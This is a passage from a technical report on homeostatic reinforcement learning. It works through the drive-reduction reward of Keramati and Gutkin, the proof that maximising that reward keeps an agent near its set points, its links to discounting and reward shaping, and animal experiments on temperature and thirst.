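# Homeostatic reinforcement learning and agents that model their own internal variables

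## Background: homeostasis, drives and reinforcement learning

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a theory of how animals learn to look after their bodies, and a method for building machines that do the same. An agent is any system that senses its situation and acts on it. Its internal variables are quantities inside its body or hardware that its behaviour can change, such as energy, temperature or battery charge. An action earns reward if it brings these variables closer to the values at which the agent works best, and the agent learns from that reward how to behave. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) set out the theory by combining earlier work on the physiology of self-regulation and the computer science of learning from reward.

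Suppose a robot has a battery that holds 100 units of charge. Each step uses one unit, and at zero the robot stops permanently. A charger stands on the far side of the room, twenty steps away, behind some shelves. Charge is the robot's one internal variable. The positions of the robot, the shelves and the charger make up its external situation. The robot can raise its charge only by changing that situation, which means crossing the room.

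### Keeping internal variables in range

Homeostasis means keeping internal variables within the range in which a system can function. The idea comes from the French physiologist Claude Bernard, who argued in 1878 that an animal can live independently of its surroundings only if its "internal environment", the blood plasma and lymph around its tissues, stays constant. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Situating homeostasis in organisms*, read him as claiming only that the body maintains conditions under which its tissues can function. They note that he thought only birds and mammals live this way (a frog grows sluggish when the air cools). The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in the 1920s and allowed for the same variation by choosing *homeo-*, from the Greek for "similar", over *homo-*, "same". In Cannon's figures, human body temperature moves between 36.3 °C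 and 37.3 °C on a normal day. A person can survive a fall to 24 °C but cannot be active at that temperature, and a lasting 42 to 43 °C is dangerous because certain proteins in nerve cells coagulate.

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby turned such limits into a general account of survival. An organism has certain essential variables, and it lives as long as each of them stays within its viability bounds, the limits beyond which the agent dies or stops working. The robot's lower bound is zero charge. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Ashby's 1960 work and gives a precise definition of success. An observer picks a "good set" of acceptable states of the agent and its environment together. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some non-empty set of states that the pair never leaves once inside it. The definition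 needs to cover the pair because a robot with 15 units of charge left is within its viability bounds, but if the charger is twenty steps away it will run out before getting there, and the battery reading alone would not show this.

Viability bounds leave open where inside the range the variable should sit. A set point settles that: it is a target value, say 80 units for the robot. The simplest machinery for holding a variable near its set point is negative feedback, in which a device measures the variable, compares it with the set point and pushes against the difference. James Watt's steam-engine governor works this way with a set point built into the mechanism, and a household thermostat does so with an adjustable one. In 1965 the physiologist H. T. Hammel modelled temperature control in mammals as a loop of the same kind:

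$$R - R_0 = a\,(T_h - T_{set})$$

Here $R$ is the animal's metabolic rate, $R_0$ its resting rate, $T_h$ the temperature of the hypothalamus (a region at the base of the brain) and $T_{set}$ the set point. The constant $a$ is negative for heat production, because the animal has to produce more heat when $T_h$ falls below $T_{set}$. If the shortfall in temperature doubles, so does the extra heat.

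Physiologists dispute whether the body contains anything that should be called a "set point". Bechtel and Bich review evidence that several fairly independent circuits control shivering, sweating and blood flow, and that no component stores a target or compares anything with it. On that view, 37 °C is just the temperature at which the circuits balance. Keramati and Gutkin, replying to an older version of this objection, argue that the mathematics is the same either way, because any system that settles at a balance point can be given an energy function that is lowest at that point, and this function can be treated as distance from a target. This seems right for the reward formula, but it doesn't settle whether the body has set points.

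A more practical weakness of negative feedback is that it acts only after something has gone wrong. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, illustrated the alternative with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain increases heat production when blood temperature falls, but the blood has to cool first. If ice-cold air blows past the cow, however, a sensitive thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body responds before the blood cools.

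Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the word allostasis ("stability through change") in 1988 for regulation that acts before a disturbance arrives, or moves the set point in anticipation of it. One of Sterling's examples is insulin, which an animal learns to release at the sight or smell of food, before sugar from the food reaches its blood. The biologist Martin Moore-Ede had described an experiment, retold by Bechtel and Bich, in which anticipation and feedback can be seen separately in one animal. The experiment delayed a squirrel monkey's night by eight hours. The next morning the monkey's temperature still rose at the old hour, but only to 70% of its active-phase level, and it rose the rest of the way when the lights came on. A robot that charges its battery to 100 instead of the usual 80 before a long haul is also using a form of allostasis.

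### Hull's drives

In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull based a theory of motivation on homeostasis. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a need in Hull's theory as a deviation of the internal state from its optimum, and drive as what links the need to behaviour that removes it. Hull held that an animal comes to repeat whatever reduces its drive. A hungry rat that presses a lever and gets food will press again because the food made it less hungry. Homeostatic reinforcement learning keeps Hull's term but defines drive as a number that measures how far the internal variables are from their set points, and drive reduction as the fall in that number after an action. Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation through the 1940s and 1950s, then lost support as animal experiments produced evidence against it. For example,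 food delivered straight into a vein turned out not to be rewarding.

A feedback loop alone doesn't give the robot a way to reach the charger. Suppose it has 30 units left. Its drive is high, so the loop issues the command "go and charge", but the command contains no information about the shelves. Keramati and Gutkin make a similar criticism of physiological feedback models, arguing that a corrective action such as "go eat" is not a strategy for finding food in a changing and uncertain world. Drive is the robot's only measure of progress, and every step raises it by using a unit of charge. The first nineteen of the twenty steps to the charger therefore raise the drive by the same amount as nineteen steps in the wrong direction. Keramati and Gutkin note a related problem in Hull's theory: people work for money, and animals for a light that predicts food, although neither money nor a light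 reduces any drive.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning deals with delayed results of this sort. In the standard formulation, which Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* lay out, time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some state $s$, which for the robot means its position plus its battery reading. It chooses an action $a$, such as a step forward, and then finds itself in a new state $s'$ with a reward $r$, which is simply a number. A policy is a rule that fixes how likely the agent is to choose each action in each state. The agent's aim is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less: each further step into the future multiplies the weight of a reward by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. The value of an action in a state is the discounted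 total that the agent can expect from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for docking at its charger and no reward for anything else. If it will dock on its twentieth step from now, the value of the first step is $10 \times 0.9^{19}$, or about 1.35, when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and about 8.3 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

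The robot knows none of these values at the start. It learns them from the reward prediction error, the gap between what it expected and what it got:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Q-learning, one of the best-known algorithms, moves $Q(s,a)$ by some fraction of $\delta$ after every step. Take the fraction to be one half, let all values start at zero and each run end at the dock, and leave the battery reading out of the state for the moment. The first time the robot docks, $\delta$ is 10 and the value of the last step rises to 5. On the next trip, the step before the last one brings no reward, but it leads to a position where the best action now has a value of 5. So $\delta$ is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the value of that step rises to 2.25. Over many trips the value of docking works its way back across the room, until a step towards the charger looks better than a step away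 from it even at a distance of twenty. A light that predicts food can acquire value by the same route, which takes care of Hull's trouble with it. (Keramati and Gutkin follow the common view that dopamine neurons in the midbrain carry the signal $\delta$.)

Q-learning is model-free, which means it learns values without learning how its environment works. A model-based algorithm also learns to predict the next state and reward, and uses those predictions to plan.

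Yoshida and colleagues observe that in standard reinforcement learning the designer decides the rewards in advance, as with the 10 points for docking, and the theory doesn't explain which things should be rewarding for a living creature. The designer can easily choose badly. If the run continues after docking, a robot that gets 10 points each time does best to dock, back out and dock again all day, even with a full battery. Keramati and Gutkin point out that psychology has a circular definition of reward, in which animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek. Moerland and colleagues add, following earlier work by Chentanez and others, that an animal's reward signal comes from its own neurons rather than an external source, so the state of its body can affect the reward.

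Homeostatic reinforcement learning fills this gap with Hull's drive. It defines reward as the reduction in drive, and an ordinary learning algorithm then finds the way to the charger. Docking earns a large reward when the battery is at 20 units and none when it is at the set point. This loss of reward is called satiation. The state must also include the battery reading, because the agent should act differently at the same spot on the floor when the battery is at 90 units than when it is at 20.

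### Observing, valuing and predicting

An agent may observe an internal variable such as its battery level, receive reward that depends on the variable, or predict how the variable will change. Each of these can happen without the other two. Describing the agent as "aware of" its battery blurs these differences, which matter a good deal later in this report.

A laptop's battery icon is an example of observation alone, since it reads and displays the charge without any reward or forecast. For reward alone, suppose the robot has only a camera, while its trainer reads the battery through a cable and gives the robot points whenever the charge moves towards 80. Docking is then sometimes very good and sometimes worthless, for no reason the robot can see, and the best it can learn is a compromise such as visiting the charger at regular intervals. An example of prediction alone is a smoke alarm that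 counts the days since its installation and beeps when, by its maker's calculation, the battery should be nearly flat. It has no voltmeter and gets no reward for a fresh battery.

Interoception is the agent's sensing of its own internal variables, and an internal-state model is a prediction, learned or given, of how those variables will change with time and action. Most homeostatic agents in the literature have had interoception and a reward that depends on the sensed variables, but no internal-state model. Yoshida and colleagues describe most earlier studies as model-free in this sense. They propose an intermediate design, "partially model-based", in which the agent knows the dynamics of its own body but nothing about the outside world, much as people can usually tell when they will next be hungry even in an unfamiliar town. A model-free agent's values do forecast future reward, which depends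 on its future internal state, but they don't specify what that state will be, such as its charge in an hour.

The classic argument that a regulator must contain a model is the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby proved in a 1970 paper. In their set-up, a system produces a random event, the regulator responds to it, and the event and response together determine an outcome. Regulation is best when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how widely they scatter. An optimal regulator never varies its response to the same event in a way that leads to different outcomes, because it could reduce the entropy by shifting probability towards whichever of those outcomes is already more common. If several responses lead to the same outcome, picking among them at random is needlessly complex, so the simplest regulator always picks the same one. The theorem therefore proves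 that the simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each state of the system, but not that it has a model of the system in any ordinary sense.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post that works through the proof, shows how little the theorem requires. A regulator that does the same thing whatever happens can satisfy it. The theorem defines good regulation as low entropy in the outcome, which depends only on how constant the outcome is. A thermostat that holds a living room at 350 °F can therefore satisfy the theorem too, and a robot whose battery is always flat counts as regulating its charge perfectly.

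Keramati and Gutkin cite the theorem as a reason why an animal must learn a model, "either explicit or implicit", of its environment to regulate its internal variables. The proof does not support a claim that strong. Virgo and colleagues offer a more general theorem in its place. Whenever an agent regulates something, an observer can consistently treat it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as sensory input comes in. But these beliefs may be trivial, and the observer chooses whether to attribute them. They are also about the environment, even when the agent is regulating its own body. So neither theorem gives any reason to expect a robot that keeps its battery charged to have a model of its battery.

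## How deviation from a set point becomes reward

A robot with no model of its battery can still learn to keep it charged if its reward depends on the charge in a suitable way. Keramati and Gutkin gave a formula for such a reward in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and kept it in their 2014 paper. They mention a 2006 system by George Konidaris and Andrew Barto that already rewarded an agent for a fall in drive, and an agent that Hugues Bersini described in 1994, which was punished whenever an internal variable left its permitted zone. Keramati and Gutkin added an explicit formula for the drive and a proof that any agent maximizing this reward also stays as close as possible to its set points.

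### The drive and the reward

Let $h_1, \dots, h_N$ be the agent's internal variables and $h_1^*, \dots, h_N^*$ their set points. Together the variables make up the internal state $H$. The drive is

$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^n}$$

The drive is the $m$-th root of a sum in which each term is the absolute difference between a variable and its set point, raised to the power $n$. The modeller chooses $n$ and $m$. The drive is zero when every variable is at its set point and positive otherwise. Because the differences are added together, the modeller first has to put litres of water and degrees of temperature on a common scale, and that choice determines how much thirst is equivalent to a given chill. The drive can also be read as a measure of statistical surprise, which is discussed later with the agent's predictions.

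An action has an outcome $K_t$, which changes each variable by some amount, so that $H_{t+1} = H_t + K_t$. The reward is the drive before minus the drive after:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, an animal that is 2 units short of food but not thirsty has a drive of $\sqrt{2^4} = 4$. If it eats one unit, the drive falls to $\sqrt{1^4} = 1$, and the reward is 3. If the same animal is also 3 units short of water, its drive is $\sqrt{16 + 81} \approx 9.85$ before the meal and $\sqrt{1 + 81} \approx 9.06$ after it, so the same food at the same level of hunger gives a reward of only about 0.79.

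The papers are inconsistent about the exponents. With $m = n = 1$ the drive is the sum of the gaps, known as the city-block distance because it is how far one walks between two points on a grid of streets. The 2014 paper calls this case Euclidean, but Euclidean (straight-line) distance requires $m = n = 2$, as the 2011 paper correctly states. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues swaps the two letters, with $m$ as the power and $n$ as the root, so its condition $m > n > 1$ means the same as $n > m > 1$ in the 2014 paper. The 2011 paper combines the formula above with the condition $m > n > 2$, which must be a slip, because a hungrier animal would then value food less. With $n = 3$ and $m = 6$, for example, the drive from hunger alone is the square root of the gap, so a unit of food gives a reward of 0.41 at a hunger of 2 but only 0.27 at a hunger of 4.

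### What the shape of the drive implies

When $n > m > 1$ and the outcome doesn't carry the variable past its set point, the reward has four properties that Keramati and Gutkin want a theory of animal behavior to have. To derive them, let $x$ be the shortfall in food and $B$ the sum of the other gaps, each raised to the power $n$. Then $D = (x^n + B)^{1/m}$, and a meal of size $k$ gives a reward of $D(x) - D(x - k)$.

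A larger meal produces more reward because it leaves a smaller shortfall and therefore a lower drive. This is true for any positive $n$ and $m$.

Deprivation raises the reward of a given meal if the drive gets steeper as the shortfall grows. Whether it does depends on the second derivative:

$$\frac{\partial^2 D}{\partial x^2} = \frac{n}{m}\,x^{n-2}\,(x^n + B)^{\frac{1}{m}-2}\left[\left(\frac{n}{m} - 1\right)x^n + (n-1)B\right]$$

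Everything outside the square brackets is positive. Inside them, the first term is positive because $n > m$, and the second cannot be negative because $n > 1$. So the drive gets steeper. In the example with no thirst, one unit of food gives a reward of 3 at a hunger of 2 and 5 at a hunger of 3.

The same curvature makes the agent risk-averse. Each unit of food in a meal reduces the shortfall, so the next unit earns less reward. At a hunger of 3, a guaranteed meal of one unit earns 5. A coin toss between nothing and two units provides the same amount of food on average, but it earns either 0 or 8, which averages 4. Keramati and Gutkin also simulated an agent that started at its set point and could stay in either of two compartments. Average energy intake matched expenditure in both, but the supply was more erratic in one. The agent learned to prefer the steadier supply, because large swings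 away from the set point raise the drive more than in proportion.

An unrelated need lowers the reward because of the root. In the example, eating takes the hunger term from 16 to 1 whether or not the animal is thirsty. But a square root flattens out as the total under it grows, so taking 15 from 97 reduces the root by much less than taking 15 from 16. The condition for this is $m > 1$. (The 2014 paper prints the derivative for this property with the wrong sign, while its text and the 2011 paper have it the right way round.)

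The table gives the reward for one unit of food under four choices of exponents.

| Drive | Hunger 2 | Hunger 3 | Hunger 2 and thirst 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-block ($n = 1$, $m = 1$) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean ($n = 2$, $m = 2$) | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Squared Euclidean ($n = 2$, $m = 1$) | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| $n = 4$, $m = 2$ | 3 | 5 | 0.79 |

Later simulations often use a drive from one of the two middle rows. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) uses the Euclidean drive, so a unit of food is worth the same at any level of hunger if all other variables are at their set points. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) uses the square of that drive, so thirst has no effect on the reward for food. An agent can therefore fully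 meet the theory's definition of homeostatic and still lack some of the behaviour that Keramati and Gutkin derived from their drive.

The formula takes the absolute value of each deviation, so an excess counts the same as an equal shortfall. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$ as before, an animal that is 1 unit short of food and otherwise well gets a reward of 1 from a one-unit meal. A two-unit meal gives 0, because it leaves the animal as far above the set point as it was below. A three-unit meal gives −3. If the animal is already at its set point, even a one-unit meal gives −1. The model of salt appetite in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* has the same symmetry.

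Older models multiplied the size of an outcome by the level of deprivation, so a bigger meal always produced more reward. Keramati and Gutkin show that this product is the linear approximation to drive reduction and is accurate only for small outcomes. Under drive reduction, reward rises and then falls as meal size increases, and they suggest using this difference to distinguish the two kinds of model experimentally.

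A second need reduces the punishment for overshooting, just as it reduces the reward for eating. With a thirst of 3, an animal that eats one unit too many loses about 0.06, instead of the 1 it would lose if it weren't thirsty. Laurencon and colleagues derive the same effect for the Euclidean drive. The effect comes entirely from the root in the drive function and is a little odd as physiology, since being thirsty doesn't make overeating harmless.

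### Why maximising reward minimises deviation

An agent that maximises this reward might seem to have an incentive to let itself go hungry in order to enjoy a large meal afterwards. The proof of equivalence shows why this doesn't pay. Write $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$. The discounted sum of rewards in a task that never ends is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_t - \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

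In the last sum, count from 1 instead of 0, which turns it into $\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$. Now collect the terms. The starting drive $D_0$ appears once, with weight 1. Every later drive $D_t$ appears twice, with a total weight of $\gamma^t - \gamma^{t-1}$, which equals $-(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$. Therefore

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

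The agent can't change $D_0$, and $1 - \gamma$ is positive when $\gamma$ is below 1. The agent can therefore increase the left side only by decreasing the sum on the right, which is the discounted total of future deviations. If outcomes are random, the equation still holds for each possible run, so it also holds on average.

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$ add up to 1, so the total reward is the current drive minus a weighted average of future drives. An agent that starves itself and then eats gets a large reward for eating, but the penalty for starving comes earlier and so counts for more.

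The version above requires $\gamma^t D_t$ to shrink to zero over time, which it does if the internal variables stay within fixed limits. Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers a narrower case, in which every path ends at the set point. The version above also covers a body that keeps using energy and never comes to rest. If the run ends away from the set point, through death or shutdown, an extra term remains, and it matters a great deal for whether such agents protect themselves.

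The theorem is sound, but its derivation never uses the formula for $D$, so the same equation would hold for any quantity whose fall earns reward, even one unrelated to a body. The theorem therefore doesn't support the particular drive that Keramati and Gutkin chose. That support has to come from the behaviour the drive predicts. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the best policy. "Deviation" here means discounted deviation. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a deviation twenty steps away has about 14% of the weight of the same deviation on the next step, so the best policy may accept a large deviation later in exchange for a small reduction now.

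### Why the agent has to discount

At $\gamma = 1$ the proof breaks down because the factor $1 - \gamma$ is zero. The rewards over a path of $T$ steps then add up to $D_0 - D_T$, because the intermediate terms cancel.

The animal with a hunger of 2 and a drive of 4 (still with $n = 4$, $m = 2$ and no thirst) will gain one unit of food and lose one over the next two steps, in either order. If it gains first, its drive goes from 4 to 1 and back to 4. If it loses first, its drive goes from 4 to 9 and back to 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first order earns $3 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.3$ and the second earns $-5 + 0.9 \times 5 = -0.5$, so the agent prefers to eat first. With $\gamma = 1$, both orders earn exactly 0, and the animal could even go to the edge of starvation without reducing its total reward, as long as it returned to its starting hunger. Keramati and Gutkin predict that real animals will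 prefer to eat first.

They illustrate this with an hour's walk over a hill between fixed start and end points, during which the walker wants to stay low. Height stands for drive, so each descent is a reward and each ascent a punishment. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), these rewards and punishments add up to a fixed number, whatever the route. They argue that the height added up over the walk also depends only on the end points, but it does depend on the route, because an hour spent mostly in the valley has a lower total than an hour spent mostly on the ridge. Staying near the set point is therefore still a good aim without discounting, but the summed reward no longer measures how well an agent achieves it.

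Discounting also gives the agent a reason to act before a disturbance. In the 2011 paper an animal hears a signal that cold is coming, and chooses how far to raise its temperature by shivering. Call the rise $k$ and the later drop $l$. The animal starts at its set point, goes $k$ above it, falls to $l - k$ below it and then recovers. Adding up the three discounted rewards gives

$$V(k) = -(1-\gamma)\left[D(k) + \gamma D(l-k)\right]$$

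where $D(k)$ is the drive at a gap of $k$. Keramati and Gutkin report that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, but not equal to it, the best choice is to shiver up by half of the coming drop. With the squared gap as the drive, the exact answer is $k = \gamma l/(1+\gamma)$. For a drop of 2 degrees and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about 0.95 degrees. At $\gamma = 1$ every amount of shivering has the same value, namely zero. The curvature of the drive matters here as well. If the drive is just the size of the gap, the expression in brackets is smallest at $k = 0$ for any $\gamma$ below 1, and the animal does best to wait for the cold.

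Maximising discounted reward is exactly equivalent to minimising discounted deviations only when discounting is exponential. Keramati and Gutkin say that their argument holds for any form of discounting, including the hyperbolic kind, in which the weight of a reward falls as $1/(1+t)$, but this is true only in the sense that the path matters again. In general, the weight on the drive at step $t$ is the fall in the discount weight between one step and the next. Under exponential discounting, this fall is proportional to the discount weight, so the two problems match. Under hyperbolic discounting, it is $1/(t(t+1))$, which declines much faster than the hyperbola, so the agent would minimise a more short-sighted sum of deviations than its discounting implies.

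One of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations appears to contradict the need for discounting. A learner with a single variable started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at each step. Over a million steps, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point, and it also avoided extreme deviations at other discount factors, including $\gamma = 1$. This is probably because the learner started with all its values at zero. It immediately learned that moving away was punished, but needed much more experience to learn that a later return would cancel the punishment. The algebra describes the values after learning is complete.

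An agent can do without discounting if only its final state matters. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, treat homeostatic regulation as bringing a total close to a target. The total is a starting stock plus everything the agent later receives, with one component for each need. In a finite task without discounting, this is the level at the end. They add the running stock to what the agent observes, since a policy based on the surroundings alone often can't be optimal (a robot needs its battery reading for the same reason). They also show how to convert such problems into ordinary reinforcement learning by designing the reward. However, a living body needs to stay near its target the whole time, not only end up there.

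### The link to reward shaping

Engineers have long added extra rewards to help an agent learn, such as points for getting closer to a goal, but a badly chosen reward can mislead it, as with the robot that docked all day. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues described a form of extra reward that can't mislead the agent in this way. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add

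$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based reward shaping. The discounted sum of the extra rewards reduces to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state $s_0$, so they shift every policy's total by the same amount and leave the best policy unchanged.

The review by Yoshida and colleagues notes that the homeostatic reward is related to shaping. The relation takes one line. Let the potential be minus the drive, and write $D'$ for the drive after the action. The shaping term is then $D - \gamma D'$, and

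$$D - D' = (D - \gamma D') - (1-\gamma)D'$$

So the homeostatic reward is the sum of a shaping term, which does not affect the best policy, and a small penalty proportional to the next drive. An agent that received only the penalty would have the same best policy. At $\gamma = 1$ the penalty disappears, leaving only the shaping term, which also shows why an agent without discounting has no reason to prefer one path to another.

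If a plain penalty on drive leads to the same best policy, the reason to reward the reduction in drive instead must be its effect on learning. Suppose a robot's drive is the gap between its charge and a set point of 80, and it has 20 units left, a gap of 60. Under a penalty equal to the next drive, a step that uses one unit earns −61 and a step that gains ten units from a charger earns −50. Under the difference, these rewards become −1 and +10, so only charging earns a positive reward. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, staying at a gap of 60 forever has a value of −6,000 under the penalty and 0 under the difference. A neural network estimating these values from experience would probably learn the second set more easily, because it doesn't have to pick out small differences between large negative numbers.

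### Rival definitions compared

In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared definitions of homeostatic reward from earlier studies and found that the difference of drives performed best. They trained agents with simulated bodies using deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policy and the values. The agents controlled their movements continuously, rather than choosing from a few actions such as "eat" or "drink", and their reward depended only on information available inside the agent.

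Laurencon and colleagues report that the total reward in that study also included a penalty based on the agent's sense of its own body, and that a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostasis. The theory leads us to expect that failure, since such a reward doesn't fall as the agent becomes sated. It is more informative that the difference reward outperformed other homeostatic rewards, because theory alone doesn't settle how quickly an agent will learn. However, this result comes from a workshop paper that tested one kind of simulated body and one family of learning methods, and the ranking might differ in a discrete task with a few states.

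The 2024 study of nutrition by Yoshida and colleagues shows how the reward looks in use. The agent is a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints and two nutrients, each with a set point of 0 and viability bounds at −1 and 1. Its homeostatic reward is

$$R_h = 100\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

with the squared Euclidean drive. A piece of food adds 0.1 to one nutrient. Ignoring the slow loss through metabolism, eating it at a shortfall of 0.2 earns $100 \times (0.04 - 0.01) = 3$. At a shortfall of 0.1 the same food earns 1, and at the set point it earns −1.

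The factor of 100 affects the best policy only because the reward includes other terms. To make training easier, the designers also subtract small penalties for tilting the body away from upright and for the force the joints apply. The factor therefore determines how heavily a given reduction in drive weighs against effort. Without these penalties, scaling the reward would not change the best policy. (*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) likewise defines the reward only up to a constant factor.) With them, the equivalence proof does not strictly apply to the whole reward, because the agent may accept a somewhat larger deviation to save effort.

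### Continuous time

The theory so far treats time as discrete steps. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) object to this on two grounds in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*. First, they write that the internal state in the original formulation stays fixed while the agent does nothing, so an agent that reaches its set point once can rest forever. Second, the discount factor counts actions instead of time, so a quick snack and a day's hunt discount the next reward equally if each is a single action.

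The first complaint applies more to how Keramati and Gutkin presented the theory than to discrete time. A discrete-time model can easily include a steady loss, as the nutrition study does by subtracting 0.00015 from each nutrient at every step, and the equivalence proof above holds whatever causes the drive to change. The second complaint is a real limitation whenever actions differ in length.

In the continuous version, the agent's state $\zeta$ combines the gaps between its internal variables and their set points with what it perceives of its surroundings. The state changes all the time, through the body's own processes, the agent's actions, the passage of time (a change of season, for instance) and chance. The reward at each moment is the rate at which the drive is falling, and the discount depends on the time that has passed. Write $J$ for the discounted total of future drive, now an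 integral instead of a sum. Integration by parts then takes the place of the regrouping of terms in the earlier proof, and the value $V$ of a policy at time $t$ comes out as

$$V = D_t + \ln(\gamma)\,J$$

Since $\ln(\gamma)$ is negative for $\gamma$ below 1, the policy with the highest value is again the one with the smallest deviation. The two versions are nearly the same when $\gamma$ is close to 1. For example, when $\gamma$ is 0.99, $-\ln(\gamma)$ is 0.01005, while the $1 - \gamma$ in the discrete formula is 0.01.

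What changes most is how the agent learns. Q-learning works badly with very short time steps, because a single action that lasts a moment hardly affects the future, and the values of good and bad actions become almost equal. Laurencon and colleagues use the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation instead, which is the continuous counterpart of the rule that links the value of one step to the value of the next:

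$$-\ln(\gamma)\,J^*(\zeta) = \min_a\left[D + \frac{\partial J^*}{\partial \zeta}\cdot f(\zeta, a)\right]$$

Here $J^*$ is the smallest achievable total of future deviation, and $f(\zeta, a)$ is the rate at which the state changes under action $a$. The best action minimises the present drive plus the rate at which future deviation grows. One neural network learns $J^*$ and another learns $f$, which includes a model of the internal state. The agent is given the drive function instead of learning it.

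Laurencon and colleagues tested the method in a square arena with two resources, whose set points were 1 and 2. The agent could walk, run, eat or sleep. Fatigue limited what it could do but did not count towards the drive. By 6,000 steps the agent was beginning to hold the first resource near its set point, and by 8,000 it was approaching the second as well. By 14,000 it walked straight to whichever resource it needed. Early in training, however, its internal levels fell below zero and the simulation carried on, whereas an animal whose reserves ran out would have died before it learned where the food was. They present the experiment as a proof of concept, and it does show that the equations can drive learning.

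## What the theory explains in animals and where it fails

The equivalence proof holds for any drive function, so the evidence for this particular one has to come from animals. Keramati and Gutkin modelled two older experiments, one on body temperature and one on thirst. For each, they chose the free parameters to match the first part of the data and then predicted the rest with the same values. They explained this in reply to an *eLife* reviewer who suspected that their results came purely from tuning. The parameter values still differ between the two experiments, which used different species. Other groups have since applied the theory to salt.

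### Conditioned tolerance to ethanol

Ethanol lowers a rat's body temperature. In a 1980 experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, which Keramati and Gutkin retell, experimenters injected rats with ethanol every day after the same distinctive cue and took their temperature 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes later. The rats' temperature fell markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got only the cue, and their temperature rose above normal. After four days without ethanol, the response to the cue had weakened, and the next injection again had a stronger cooling effect.

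Plain negative feedback can't produce this pattern, because the temperature is still at its set point when the cue appears. Once the ethanol takes effect, a feedback loop responds the same way on the eighth day as on the first. On the ninth day the loop has nothing to correct, and if the temperature did rise, feedback would push it back down. If the rats had only become better at breaking down ethanol, the drop would have shrunk, but there would have been no overshoot. The overshoot on the ninth day is therefore the strongest evidence that the rats had learned to warm up at the cue.

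In the simulation, an agent sees the cue and either starts a warming response or does nothing. Ethanol follows an hour later in both cases. The value of each choice is the discounted sum of drive reductions over the next 24 hours. Warming offsets part of the temperature drop that ethanol causes, so it brings less punishment than doing nothing, and the agent gradually learns to choose it. Averaged over 500 simulated agents, the temperature drop fades much as it did in the rats. When the ethanol stops, the same response raises the temperature above the set point.

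The modellers supplied the time course of the warming response, and the agent learned only whether to use it. The simulation therefore explains why rats learn to warm up at the cue, but not how they match the heat to the dose. Keramati and Gutkin distinguish their account from allostasis, which they interpret as covering only reflexes such as shivering. Their agent could also learn to press a lever for warmth.

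### Water by mouth and by tube

Hull's theory could not easily explain why food delivered into a vein meets a need without being rewarding. David McFarland reported in 1969 that the same was true of water delivered into the stomach. Thirsty birds first learned to peck a green key to get drinking water. Then the green key stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead. One group received it in the mouth, and the other received the same amount through a tube into the stomach. Both groups stopped pecking the green key. The birds that could drink pecked the yellow key more and more, then less as they became sated, but the birds with the tube did not take up pecking it.

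But the birds' bodies did register water from the tube. When McFarland gave groups of birds different proportions of water by the two routes at once, every group stopped pecking after the same total amount.

Keramati and Gutkin's repair is to calculate reward from an estimate, $\hat{K}_t$, of what an outcome will do to the internal state. The animal gets this estimate from taste and other sensations in the mouth:

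$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + \hat{K}_t)$$

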